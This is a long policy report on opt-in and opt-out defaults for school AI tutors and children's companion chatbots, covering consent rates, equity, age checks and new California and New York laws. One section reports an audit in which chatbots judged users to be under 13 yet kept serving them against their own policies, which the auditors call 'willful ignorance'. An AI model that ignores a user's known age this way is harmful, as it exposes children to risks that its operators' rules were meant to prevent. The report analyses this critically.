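Opt-in does not always leave out the children at most risk. Koning and van der Rijst followed 691 Dutch pupils who had all taken part in an alcohol study under opt-out. When their school switched to opt-in, 51% took part. Those who did not were more often girls and tended to be older. They also drank more on average, but in the researchers' statistical model, drinking did not clearly predict who lacked consent. Pupils aged 16 and over could decide for themselves, which may explain much of the age difference.

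Most parents who don't return a form are probably not refusing. *Parents' perceptions of parental consent procedures for social science research* cites a finding by Ellickson and Hawes that about ten times as many of these parents were willing to consent as unwilling. Schools can recover many of the missing forms. Esbensen, Melde and colleagues (2008), in *Active Parental Consent in School-Based Research*, obtained consent for 79% of more than 4,500 pupils in 29 American middle schools. A district that prefers opt-in for safety can therefore avoid leaving out many of these children by paying someone to follow up with their parents.

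These figures may not apply to consent forms for chatbots, because children have more reason to press their parents for a chatbot than for a survey. Parents may also have avoided the weight study because of its subject. The families most likely to be missing under any opt-in rule are those the school struggles to reach, and they may not be the families missing from a study of drinking.

### Who already uses chatbots, and for what

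American teenagers from minority and lower-income families do not lack access to chatbots. 68% of Black and Hispanic teenagers used them, compared with 58% of White teenagers, according to Pew figures reported by Dataconomy. Teenagers differ more in how they use chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI*, about 20% of teenagers in households earning under $75,000 a year do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in households earning more. The breakdown does not cover parents' education.

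"Help" could mean an explanation or a finished essay, and the survey does not distinguish between them. But in the Chinese homework study, most of the loss in exam scores was among pupils who seemed to have the chatbot do the work. If many heavy users do the same, lower-income pupils are already losing more from open chatbots, and turning another one on by default would add to their losses. Black and Hispanic teenagers were also more likely than White teenagers to call chatbots very helpful for schoolwork. This is weak evidence that chatbots help them learn, since pupils in the Turkish trial who had copied answers did not think they had learned less.

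Pew found that 21% of Black teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, about twice the share among Hispanic or White teenagers. The survey does not show why, but some Black teenagers may have found it harder to see a counsellor, in which case they have more to gain or lose, depending on how good the chatbot is.

### Richer and poorer districts

Schools in poorer areas have had less help in preparing for AI. By autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers to use it, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts, according to figures from the research organisation RAND cited in AccuTrain's *Access to AI Training Remains Uneven for Teachers*. RAND also found that 25% of principals in the lowest-poverty schools said their school or district had provided guidance on AI, compared with 13% in the highest-poverty schools. A RAND researcher told Education Week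 (2025) that schools in low-poverty districts were more likely to have time to experiment.

More recent evidence shows a smaller gap. *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) surveyed 1,254 American principals between December 2025 and February 2026. Ninety per cent said their teachers were using AI by June 2025, but 58% of the schools had no written policy on it and 76% had no licence for an AI tutor. The paper combined seven measures, including policy, training and tutoring, into an index of how far each school had integrated AI. Schools that were one standard deviation more disadvantaged scored 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations lower.

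Private and charter schools scored even lower, by 0.23 to 0.44 standard deviations, so a low score does not necessarily indicate a poor school. It does not prove weak supervision either, because the index also counts the principal's own use of AI and plans for the future. Still, Campos and Singleton argue that schools now differ more in their capacity to supervise AI than in their access to it, and the learning trials suggest that this capacity matters a lot.

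District size accounted for about a third of the gap between richer and poorer public schools, and spending per pupil explained little beyond that. A small district may have no one with time to write a policy or train teachers. Several districts could share that work through a regional service, and K-12 Dive reports that RAND recommended something similar. They may not get much federal help. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reports that education-technology experts told senators in June that the resources were lacking.

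### Equal enrolment with unequal use

An opt-out default can close the gap in enrolment while widening the gap in use. The invented figures below are for two groups of 1,000 pupils, one with more support at home and school. Under opt-in, half of the pupils who enrol become regular users. Under opt-out, a third of enrolled pupils become regular users in the better-supported group, and a sixth in the other.

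| | Better-supported pupils | Less-supported pupils | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled under opt-in | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Regular users under opt-in | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Enrolled under opt-out | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Regular users under opt-out | 300 | 150 | 150 |

If regular use helps, opt-out in this example benefits three times as many less-supported pupils as opt-in, but it also widens the gap between the two groups. A district that mainly wants to raise the attainment of its weakest pupils should still prefer opt-out here. A district that has promised to narrow the gap will miss its target, and it would not be able to tell why from an enrolment report.

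The remedy is to make children's use depend less on support at home, as Tennessee did by putting practice in the school timetable. This may be harder for a high-poverty district that has not trained its teachers.

### When a district turns AI off

A ban can also widen gaps, because it removes the AI tools that schools provide but leaves the ones on children's phones. *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026) reports that before September, pupils in Los Angeles could use approved AI tools if they were at least 13, had completed digital citizenship lessons and had reviewed the district's rules. The ban ended this access but could not affect what pupils did at home.

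Parents' supervision of chatbot use is uneven. In the Pew survey, 53% of parents had discussed AI with their teenager and 39% had not, while 31% were unsure whether their teenager used chatbots, Courthouse News reports. No known survey shows whether poorer parents supervise chatbots less. But when a school turns off a good AI tutor, a pupil whose parents can explain algebra, or pay someone who can, loses little, while a pupil without that help may be left with an open chatbot that gives answers.

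A court has ordered New Mexico to improve results for its most underserved pupils, and officials there use Amira, an AI program that assesses children's reading. In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, Casap argues that blanket bans could deprive such children of early help. This is a good reason to exempt tools that teachers use for a specific purpose, provided they work, but a much weaker reason to keep a general-purpose chatbot on.

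How much pupils lose from a ban depends on the kind of access it ends. If a school had given pupils unsupervised use of a chatbot that would do their homework, turning it off takes away little of value, and the pupils who relied on it most may even learn more.

### Vulnerable children and the risks

An opt-out default exposes the children who might benefit from a chatbot to its risks as well. The depression screening programme was meant to reach more pupils at high risk, but a general-purpose chatbot could either comfort or endanger those pupils. The children most drawn to a chatbot that acts like a friend tend to have more stress and worse family relationships.

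The default changes how many vulnerable children use a product, but not how safe it is for them. If a chatbot does vulnerable children more harm than good on average, enrolling more of them makes the inequality worse, even if enrolment looks representative. *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) reports parents' complaint that schools are experimenting on children with unproven technology, and an opt-out default would include more children in that experiment.

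The fairness argument for an opt-out default is strongest for a tutor that keeps to school subjects. A district can offer vulnerable pupils more time with a counsellor without relying on a chatbot to identify them.

### Who opts out, and what their children do in class

No known study compares families who opt out of school AI with those who don't. The nearest examples concern laptops and tablets. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 600 people in Lower Merion, an affluent suburb of Philadelphia, signed a petition to keep parents' right to opt their children out of digital devices. The district replied that it could not feasibly let hundreds of pupils opt out of technology essential to the curriculum. WHYY's *Some Lower Merion parents don’t want their kids to use tech* reports that school board members said they were considering other responses to parents' concerns.

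Refusals can be much rarer than the controversy suggests. A science teacher in Seattle told Education Week (2026) that about five of her 170 pupils each year, or 3%, choose not to use a laptop. A Seattle parent was at first told by the school that her son had to use a computer, and got an exception only after persisting. When opting out means arguing with the school, it favours parents with time and confidence, much as a complicated opt-in form does. If those parents are right that a tool is harmful, their children avoid it while other children keep using it. Letting parents refuse by text would reduce that advantage.

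Pupils whose parents have opted out still need other work to do. One boy given alternative assignments told his parents he felt lucky not to have to use an iPad, according to Education Week's 2026 report on parents who have gone to court over school technology. Russo's *Shut up about edtech opt-outs* includes the opposing view that opt-outs create a "dual classroom", can isolate pupils and leave teachers to prepare every activity twice.

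Both outcomes are possible, depending partly on how many parents refuse. At Seattle's rate, a class of 30 would have about one pupil whose parents refused, and that pupil may feel singled out. If a fifth of parents refused, there would be six, who could work as a group but would need a properly planned lesson.

A pupil whose parent refuses an AI tutor can often do the same exercise on paper, with worked examples and feedback from the teacher. This need not be a worse lesson, since notes and textbooks worked about as well as the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial. The school should mark both versions the same way, and no test should require the chatbot. The school should also avoid pairing the pupil with a classmate who is using the tool, since the parent may have objected to that. If a teacher cannot devise an equivalent task, the district should reconsider whether parents have a choice.

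### What to measure for each group

To see which children gain and which lose, a district can compare pupils by family income, race, disability, home language and earlier grades. It should also track pupils whose parents opted out as a separate group.

| Measure | What to count | What a gap between groups could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Pupils with access, with separate totals for refusals, unanswered messages and parents the school could not reach | Some parents object more, or never got the message |
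| Regular use | Pupils who reach a level set in advance, such as 30 minutes a week, as a share of all eligible pupils | Some pupils lack time, a device, encouragement or interest |
| Learning | Scores on tests taken without AI, compared with similar pupils who did not have the tool | The tool, or the way teachers use it, suits some pupils better |
| Incidents | Safety alerts and reports from pupils, parents and staff, per 1,000 regular users | Some pupils face more risk, or are more likely to report it |

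Gaps between small groups can be misleading. If two groups have 200 pupils each and about half of each uses the tutor regularly, a difference of up to ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. Differences in learning are even harder to detect. A simple comparison would need about 2,450 pupils with the tutor and 2,450 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, the size found in Tennessee's second year. Adjusting for earlier test scores would reduce that number, but most districts would still have to combine several years of data or work with neighbouring districts to compare the effect across groups.

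Incident counts need the most careful interpretation, because many children tell no adult about a bad experience with a chatbot. If a group has no reported incidents, the children in it may have no adult they trust enough to tell. An anonymous question in a yearly pupil survey would give the district a second source of data on these incidents.

The pattern across the four measures can help the district choose a remedy. If one group has low enrolment because its parents never replied, staff can phone them or translate the message. If groups enrol equally but use the tool unequally, changing the default again will achieve little, and setting aside lesson time to use it is more likely to help. After a serious incident, the district should restrict the feature involved without waiting for statistically reliable numbers.

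## Age checks and the laws that rely on them

A default for minors works only if the service knows which users are minors. School accounts rarely have this problem, because the district knows each pupil's grade. But a company whose chatbot anyone can open at home has to determine users' ages itself. If it mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, a companion that should be off by default will be on, and they will also miss any protections meant for teenagers.

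### How a service can find out someone's age

The cheapest method is self-declaration, in which the user types a birth date or ticks a box. It collects very little data, but it fails whenever a child gives a false answer. In Common Sense Media's census, chatbot use was only 13 percentage points lower among 9-to-12-year-olds than among 13-to-15-year-olds, which suggests the usual minimum age of 13 keeps few children out. Some of the younger children may have had a parent's permission, so the figure does not measure how many evaded the age check.

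Age estimation makes an informed guess at a user's age instead of relying on the age they give. A system might analyse a selfie, a voice recording or how someone uses an account. ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a law firm's guide to the state's social media rules, distinguishes this from inference, which draws on verified information such as records linked to a confirmed email address. Both methods are least reliable near the age limit, because a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old can look and write alike.

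A document check compares the user with a passport, driving licence or official record. It is usually the most accurate method, but it requires the most sensitive data and can exclude people without a suitable document.

New York's social media rules, which take effect on 25 January 2027, limit how often an age check may pass a minor as an adult. According to Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*, the limit is 0.1% for children up to age 7, 1% at ages 8 to 13, 2% at 14 and 15, 8% at 16, and 15% at 17. An accredited outside tester must certify each method every year. The rates exclude users who refuse the check or get an inconclusive result, so a service also needs a rule for them.

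A method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to get round it. More than 2% of teenagers may still evade age checks, because the test covers only attempts to defeat one method and does not count teenagers who move to a service with no check.

### What chatbots did when a child gave an age

Popular chatbots can often detect that a user is a child, but in the only known audit of this, they continued the conversation anyway. For *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), researchers ran 1,050 scripted conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026, without signing in. In 720 of them, the supposed user was 5, 7, 9 or 11 years old, and the spelling matched that age.

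Some messages gave the user's age or school grade, while others only hinted at it, for example by asking for help with simple sums or naming a children's programme. After each message the researchers asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. They ended every conversation by asking for a short poem about dogs, to see whether the chatbot would still answer.

| What the user had revealed | Guesses that correctly put the child under 13 |
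|---|---|
| One hint | 19% |
| Six hints | 42% |
| Age or grade, with no earlier hints | 93% |
| Age or grade, after six hints | 99% |

No chatbot blocked a user it had estimated to be under 13, although all five companies' policies barred children of that age (Google made an exception for accounts supervised by a parent). In two of the 720 conversations, the chatbot suggested involving a trusted adult, but it didn't mention a parent's consent in either. ChatGPT once calculated from a birth date that the user was five, then estimated the user's age as 16 in its next reply.

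A company's duties under COPPA can depend on whether it knows that a user is a child. US guidance accepts that a company can sometimes learn this from the child's own statement. The researchers argue that a statement to a chatbot should count, and they ask regulators to clarify the point.

The auditors also accuse the chatbots of "willful ignorance". The chatbots guessed the ages of supposed teenagers and adults more readily than those of children, yet they used childish language with children whose age they would not state. That pattern could come from a deliberate decision to avoid knowing, or from a general instruction not to guess about personal characteristics, which is a common precaution. The audit shows that the services took no action, but it can't show why.

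After six hints, the chatbots correctly identified ten of 15 five-year-olds as under 13, but only one of 15 eleven-year-olds. The children most likely to be using a chatbot alone are therefore among the hardest to identify from what they type.

Getting a chatbot to act on a stated age appears to be easy. The researchers instructed a test chatbot, built on Google's Gemini 3 model, to end the chat and refer the user to a parent once it was confident that the user was under 13. It did so in 59 out of 60 conversations in which a child revealed an age or grade straight away. When the child gave only a single hint of their age, it did so in six out of 72 conversations, all with supposed five-year-olds. The researchers describe this kind of check as a minimum, because it mainly stops children who aren't trying to hide their age.

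The researchers never signed in, so they did not test systems that estimate age from a user's account. But children can also use these chatbots without an account, and then parents have no account to link to.

### OpenAI's age prediction

On 20 January 2026, as the audit was ending, OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT account holders, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The system uses signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. Its estimate can override the birth date given at sign-up, and can change as the system gathers more evidence.

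According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account that the system moves into the teenage version stays open, but ChatGPT limits content such as sexual, romantic or violent role-play and advice that promotes extreme dieting. An adult whom the system has misjudged can prove their age through a separate company, Persona, with a live selfie or an identity document.

The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the system classed minors as adults in about 12% of cases. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million minors. The figure dates from early 2026, and the system may have improved since. OpenAI has indefinitely postponed a planned "Adult Mode" that would have allowed erotic content.

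Age checks have also mistaken adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT and resented having to provide more personal information to leave it. These complaints cannot show how many adults the system misjudged.

Some of OpenAI's commercial interests discourage caution. It shows no advertisements in the teenage version, so it can lose advertising revenue and goodwill when it moves an adult there. Annual testing by an outsider, as New York requires for social media, would help show whether a company had set its age-check system to miss too many minors.

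### Character.AI's exclusion of minors

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s also works only if the company recognises them as minors. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* notes that neither Character.AI nor OpenAI has disclosed in detail how its age estimation works. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many minors Character.AI still treats as adults.

A fall in the number of known minors after a ban would not show whether the ban worked, because some teenagers may have stopped using companions while others may have moved to a company with weaker protections. Researchers would need to survey the same teenagers before and after the ban to tell these outcomes apart.

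### Missed minors and restricted adults

An age-estimation system has to balance missing minors against wrongly restricting adults. Suppose a companion app has 1,000 users, including 200 minors, 40 at each age from 13 to 17. The table compares two age-estimation systems with two approaches that don't check age.

| How the app decides | Minors it treats as adults | Adults it treats as minors |
|---|---|---|
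| No check, and everyone counts as an adult | 200 | 0 |
| No check, and everyone counts as a minor | 0 | 800 |
| Looser system, which misses 12% of minors and restricts 5% of adults | 24 | 40 |
| Stricter system, which misses 5.6% of minors and restricts 15% of adults | 11 | 120 |

The 12% is the rate reported for OpenAI, and the 5.6% is what New York's limits would allow for this mix of ages. Both adult rates are invented. Moving from the looser system to the stricter one protects 13 more minors and restricts 80 more adults, or about six adults for each minor.

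Restricting six adults for every minor may be fair if the adults lose only romantic role-play until they take a selfie, but it would be much harder to justify if they lost the whole service. KGI (2025), a Georgetown University institute that commented on New York's draft rules, likewise urged the state to balance accuracy against keeping services available, because some methods have high error rates.

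The age of the missed minors also matters. Under New York's limits, about nine of the 11 would be 16 or 17. A system with an overall rate of, say, 12% could still miss many 13-year-olds, so a legislature should ask companies for separate rates by age.

### The default when age is unknown

Some users will never prove their age, and the service must still treat them as either adults or minors. California's earlier chatbot law, *SB 243*, in effect treated them as adults. Its rules for minors applied only when the company knew a user was a minor, so a company that never asked users their age had fewer duties than one that did.

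OpenAI promised in *Building towards age prediction* that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 version when it is not confident about someone's age. This rule restricts some adults rather than risk giving children the adult version.

To reduce the number of age checks, EPIC (2025) recommended in its comments on New York's social media rules that risky features be off for everyone, with a user's age checked only if that user asks to turn them on. Applied to chatbots, this approach would make romantic role-play, for example, opt-in for adults and unavailable to minors. People who only wanted help with a recipe would not have to prove their age.

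Many adults would probably never turn the features on. But companies would have a reason to keep prompting adults to verify their age, as banks prompted customers to opt in to overdraft coverage, and daily prompts would undo much of the privacy benefit. A legislature could limit how often a company may ask.

### California's SB 1119

California's SB 1119 requires companies either to determine each user's age or to protect every user as if they were a child. It replaces the state's rule about users known to be minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and most of its duties start on 1 July.

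The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that coverage depends on what a product can do, regardless of what its maker intended, so the law probably applies to some general-purpose chatbots.

Companies will mostly rely on the phone to learn the ages of people who use chatbots through an app. Another Californian law requires operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup and send apps the user's age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. If a parent enters the right birthday, this could be more reliable than asking the child in every app. Companies will need another method for people who use a web browser, and the attorney general's proposed regulations would not let them rely on users stating their own age.

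Under the text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), a child's chatbot must start with four settings that only a parent can change. It cannot carry earlier conversations into new ones or send push notifications, and the child's use is limited to one hour per session and two hours a day in total. If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay as they are. Few parents link accounts to their children's apps, so most users whom a company recognises as children will probably keep these settings.

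The rule on memory is slightly looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who may reopen an old conversation if the company does not use it to build a lasting profile. Parents of children under 16 can also block access completely, so access is opt-out for them, while memory, notifications and longer sessions are opt-in.

Parents cannot waive the rules on how a chatbot behaves. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or using excessive flattery. The chatbot must not discourage the child from taking breaks or from telling a suitable adult about a safety concern.

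Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm caused by a breach of the main protections. Large companies must also send the attorney general a summary of an independent child-safety audit, with the first due by 2029 for existing products.

SB 1119 appears to leave a gap in protections for minors. SB 243 had required companies to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. SB 1119 deletes those provisions, seemingly from January, but their replacements do not take effect until July. California's general rule on preventing suicide and self-harm content remains in force throughout.

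The law also makes it cheaper to exclude minors than to serve them. Eichen and Leong explain that a company that identifies minors and keeps them out only has to meet the age-check rule and publish how it does so. It avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and audits. Some vendors may therefore ban minors outright instead of setting a default that parents could change.

### New York's S9051B

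New York bars a list of chatbot features for minors and for anyone whose age the company has not determined, even with a parent's consent. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) regulates "AI companions", but its text covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts to what the user types, so it includes ChatGPT and probably most AI tutors. The law lists 12 kinds of unsafe feature, including presenting the chatbot as human or as having feelings, implying a personal relationship with the user, flattery, sexual content, and encouragement to keep secrets or avoid professional help. The chatbot also may not use information about the user's health or personal matters from an earlier session.

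Companies can offer these features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. The approved methods are those in New York's social media rules, which take effect on 25 January. Until then, companies must offer at least two methods, one of which either needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They can accept a user's own word only if the user claims to be a minor. They must delete the data from the check immediately, unless another law requires them to keep it.

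| | California's SB 1119 | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | 1 January 2027 |
| Users of unknown age | The company must find out or protect everyone as a child | The unsafe features stay off |
| What a parent can change | Memory, notifications and time limits; access for under-16s | Nothing in the list of unsafe features |
| Maximum civil penalty | $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child for each violation | $25,000 per violation |
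| Who can bring a case under the law | Public prosecutors and families | The attorney general |

New York's list of prohibited behaviours is easier to state than California's system of assessments and audits, but harder to apply. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, says it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, "Well done, that's right" might be feedback or flattery, depending on how often the chatbot repeats it.

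The law bars unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct reply, which could discourage a useful response. If a pupil hints at distress while asking about algebra, a cautious company might decide that its chatbot should not ask how the pupil is. The attorney general can issue rules under the law and could clarify that chatbots may check on a child's safety.

Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, called New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). By July, 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse. A vendor that wants one product for the whole country may follow the strictest of these laws.

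### How the state laws treat AI tutors

The federal CHATBOT bill has an exemption written for AI tutors, but neither state's law does. A district in either state therefore needs to know what its tutor can talk about.

California's law probably doesn't cover a tutor that discusses only fractions and cannot meet a pupil's social needs, but it may well cover a general-purpose chatbot used as a tutor. The law exempts colleges that provide a chatbot solely for educational use, but it has no matching exemption for schools. A school district may have to comply as well as the vendor, because the law's definition of an operator includes anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state.

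If the law covers a school's chatbot, the administrator cannot change the four settings on a parent's behalf. Each parent might have to turn on memory for a tutor that uses past conversations to decide what a pupil should practise. The law allows a chatbot to keep preferences such as "educational settings", which may include a pupil's grade or reading level but probably not a record of everything the pupil has said.

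New York exempts systems offered solely for customer service, for internal business purposes, or for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance". To qualify for the last exemption, a chatbot must be unable to respond on other topics. A tutor restricted to maths might qualify, though the text doesn't mention teaching. Gemini's Guided Learning would have difficulty qualifying because it isn't limited to schoolwork.

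The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York business lobby about an earlier version of the bill, argued that the bill would cover educational tools and effectively ban minors from useful technology. The concern about educational tools still has some merit. The claim of an effective ban overstates the final text, which bars certain features but lets minors use chatbots without them. However, vendors that cannot tell whether their product complies may exclude minors anyway.

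Before renewing a contract, a district in either state can ask the vendor in writing whether it considers the product covered, which exemption it relies on, and whether the school version will lose any features in 2027. The answers also affect the default, because a tutor limited to school subjects is easier to justify as opt-out and more likely to be exempt.

### Evidence from Britain and Australia

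The largest tests of mandatory age checks concern pornography and social media. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" checks for pornography and some other harmful material. The regulator, Ofcom, opened its first investigations that month. According to *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, sites that ignored the rule had large increases in British visitors during the following month.

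Researchers found a similar shift in Louisiana and other American states that required age checks for pornography. Some users moved to sites that did not comply, where minors might see more extreme material. The traffic figures include both adults who disliked the checks and minors who could not pass them, so they don't measure how often children evaded the checks. They also don't show that the checks failed overall, because some minors may have stopped looking for pornography.

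Chatbots could lose users in the same way. CSMaP warns that restrictions may push children towards foreign providers or open models that run on a home computer, with few safeguards. The risk is greatest for teenagers who badly want a companion.

Britain's law is harder to apply to chatbots than to pornographic sites, because a regulator can inspect a site's existing material, while a chatbot writes each reply on request. Ofcom has confirmed that the law applies to generative AI, but CSMaP reported in 2025 that Ofcom had not settled how companies should comply.

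Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025, even with a parent's consent. Because this is a ban, its results would not directly predict those of an opt-in rule for companions. The number of accounts that platforms close is also a poor measure of the ban's success, since one child may have several accounts and the count does not show what children do after losing them. A legislature would learn much more from surveys of how many under-16s still use each platform and what the others use instead.

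### Privacy and free speech

Checking ages creates new records about the children the rules are meant to protect and about every adult who has to prove their age. OpenAI has conceded that identity checks are "a privacy compromise for adults" but considers them worthwhile, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

OpenAI's current arrangement limits the privacy risk of verifying age. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a birth date or an estimated age. Estimating age from chatbot use avoids the document, but the system has to analyse how people use the chatbot and what they talk about. Adults can stop this analysis by verifying their age, if their account allows it, but they may not be able to avoid both the analysis and the identity check.

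Smaller companies may have less reason to be careful. NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) notes that Character.AI's privacy terms allowed it to share data with advertising partners, and warns that age records could become valuable for targeting ads. Character.AI's bankruptcy makes this concern more pressing because a buyer may want the company's data as well as its characters. New York's requirement to delete the data after each check is a good safeguard if the state enforces it.

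The free-speech objection to age checks is that people should not have to identify themselves to read or ask questions. CSMaP recounts that American courts long treated mandatory age checks as unconstitutional, until the Supreme Court allowed a Texas law on pornographic websites to take effect in June 2025. That decision does not settle the question for chatbots, because a chatbot that can produce erotica can also explain a court ruling or a medical test. An age check on a chatbot would therefore hinder far more lawful speech than one on a pornographic site.

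California and New York partly avoid this problem because a company can let unverified users in with the restricted features turned off. The objection still has weight in New York, where the restrictions cover sexual content and replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinion. An adult who refuses to verify their age will get a blander chatbot that can still answer factual questions.

Teenagers lose more if companies respond by shutting them out. ZwillGen explains that New York's social media rules require platforms to admit teenagers even when a parent has not consented to a personalised feed, and to show them the content without personalisation. Neither state's chatbot law has a similar requirement. A legislature that wanted to protect teenagers' access to information could add one for general-purpose chatbots and leave companies free to exclude minors from products built for romance.

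## Comparing the options for a district of 10,000 pupils

People who agree about what a chatbot does to children can still disagree about its default because they judge defaults by different standards. Some want the default that most parents would choose, and others want the one that does the least damage when it is wrong for a child. Others give priority to making vendors explain their products, to parents' authority or to the child's own rights. These standards mostly favor the same default for AI companions but different defaults for AI tutors. Calculations for an imaginary district of 10,000 pupils can show which assumptions determine the result.

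### What informed parents would choose

If the default matches what most parents want, the fewest families will need to change it. Polls from 2026 show that American parents want a say, but it is less clear from them what parents would decide. The National Parents Union (2026), an advocacy group, surveyed 1,527 parents of public-school pupils. Eighty-one per cent said the law should require minors to get a parent's permission before using a chatbot, and 88% said schools should tell parents if their child will use AI. But 62% thought it important for their child's school to work out how AI can support education.

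Two polls from July had almost opposite headlines. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026), 75% of 2,000 parents supported a pause in introducing AI into schools and 25% opposed it. The National School Choice Awareness Foundation's *Most Parents Support AI in Schools, But How It's Used Matters* (2026) was based on a survey of 2,053 parents. Parents can consistently support a pause now and careful use later. The institute's figures also include no unsure parents, which may make opinion look firmer than it is.

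These polls don't measure what parents would choose once they understood a particular product. A district could find out by phoning 200 randomly chosen parents, explaining what the chatbot does well and badly, and asking whether they would want it for their child. If nearly all of them took part, the result would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. The calls would also reach parents who ignore forms, whose wishes an opt-in count misses.

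### The cost of mistakes, and who has to explain

A default that suits most families can still be the wrong choice if one kind of error is much worse than the other. This could be true of an "on" default for companions, and the same calculation applies to parents who never answer a form.

A default can also make people share what they know. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner used the term "penalty default" for a rule that the better-informed party dislikes and must reveal information to escape. Their best-known example is an English case from 1854, in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late. The court decided that the carrier did not have to pay for the mill's lost profits, because it had not known that the delay would keep the mill closed. Under that rule, a customer who wants more protection has to tell the carrier what losses a delay would cause.

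A chatbot's vendor knows far more than parents do about how the product behaves. If access is off by default, the vendor has to persuade someone to turn it on, and a careful buyer can demand test results first. This can fail, as it did under the American overdraft rule, when banks got customers' consent with advertising that confused many customers. This kind of default, called a penalty default, is therefore more likely to work with a district's purchasing staff, who can refuse to sign until the vendor answers their questions, than with parents reading a text message at work.

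### Parents' authority and children's rights

ITIF argues for parental controls because parents' wishes and children's needs vary, and a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another. By this reasoning, the district should ask parents first, or at least make refusal easy, even if most of them would say yes.

A rule that counts only parents' answers ignores teenagers, who may disagree. Klein (2026), in *Teens Say They Should Be Able to Use AI to Complete Assignments*, reports that 52% of 12-to-17-year-olds in an American survey thought using AI for assignments was innovative and should be encouraged, while 34% called it unethical. Their parents were less favourable.

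The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* gives the child's views more weight. It explains how governments should apply the Convention on the Rights of the Child to digital technology. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, so the guidance does not bind an American district, but it is useful because it treats access and protection as rights that the same child holds. The committee says governments should give children equal and effective access to digital technology, protect them from its risks, and make each child's best interests a primary consideration. It also says children should have more independence as they mature.

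Some of this guidance conflicts with what parents want. In the National Parents Union poll, 83% said the law should require chatbots to let parents see their child's conversations. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child warns schools against technology that records a child's activity and shares it with parents without the child's knowledge or consent. It also wants children to be able to use online counselling services without a parent's permission. An ordinary companion app would not qualify, because the committee expects professionals or people with appropriate training to provide such services.

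| Standard | Restricted AI tutor in lessons | Open chatbot for homework | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed parents' wishes | Unclear, but most want notice | Probably off until a parent agrees | Probably off until a parent agrees |
| Lower cost of error | On | Off | Off |
| Making the vendor explain | Off until the vendor has answered the district | Off | Off |
| Parents' authority | Ask first, or make refusal easy | Ask first | Ask first |
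| The child's rights | On, after hearing pupils' views | More say for older pupils | Caution, with separate access to counselling |

A district can reconcile most of these standards for a tutor by applying them in order. It keeps the tutor off until the vendor has shown how the tutor behaves, then tells parents and pupils about it, then turns it on for those who have not refused. This does not satisfy people who believe only an explicit yes counts as consent. For them, active choice with an "off" fallback is the better rule, even if fewer pupils learn from the tutor.

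### A formula for the learning effect

The average learning effect of a default is

enrolment × share using regularly × effect on regular users.

The formula assumes that pupils who rarely open the tutor neither gain nor lose. Suppose a district offers a tutor that pupils open when they like. Under opt-out, 95% are enrolled, 5% of those use it regularly, and regular users gain 0.20 standard deviations in a year:

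0.95 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0095.

Under an opt-in rule that lets parents reply to a text, 11% are enrolled and 20% of those become regular users:

0.11 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.0044.

All the inputs are assumptions. The enrolment rates are for text messages about schoolwork, among Washington parents who had working phone numbers. The 5% is Holt's figure for learning software. The 20% is a guess, based on the assumption that families who sign up are keener. The gain of 0.20 lies between the results in Tennessee and those of shorter trials.

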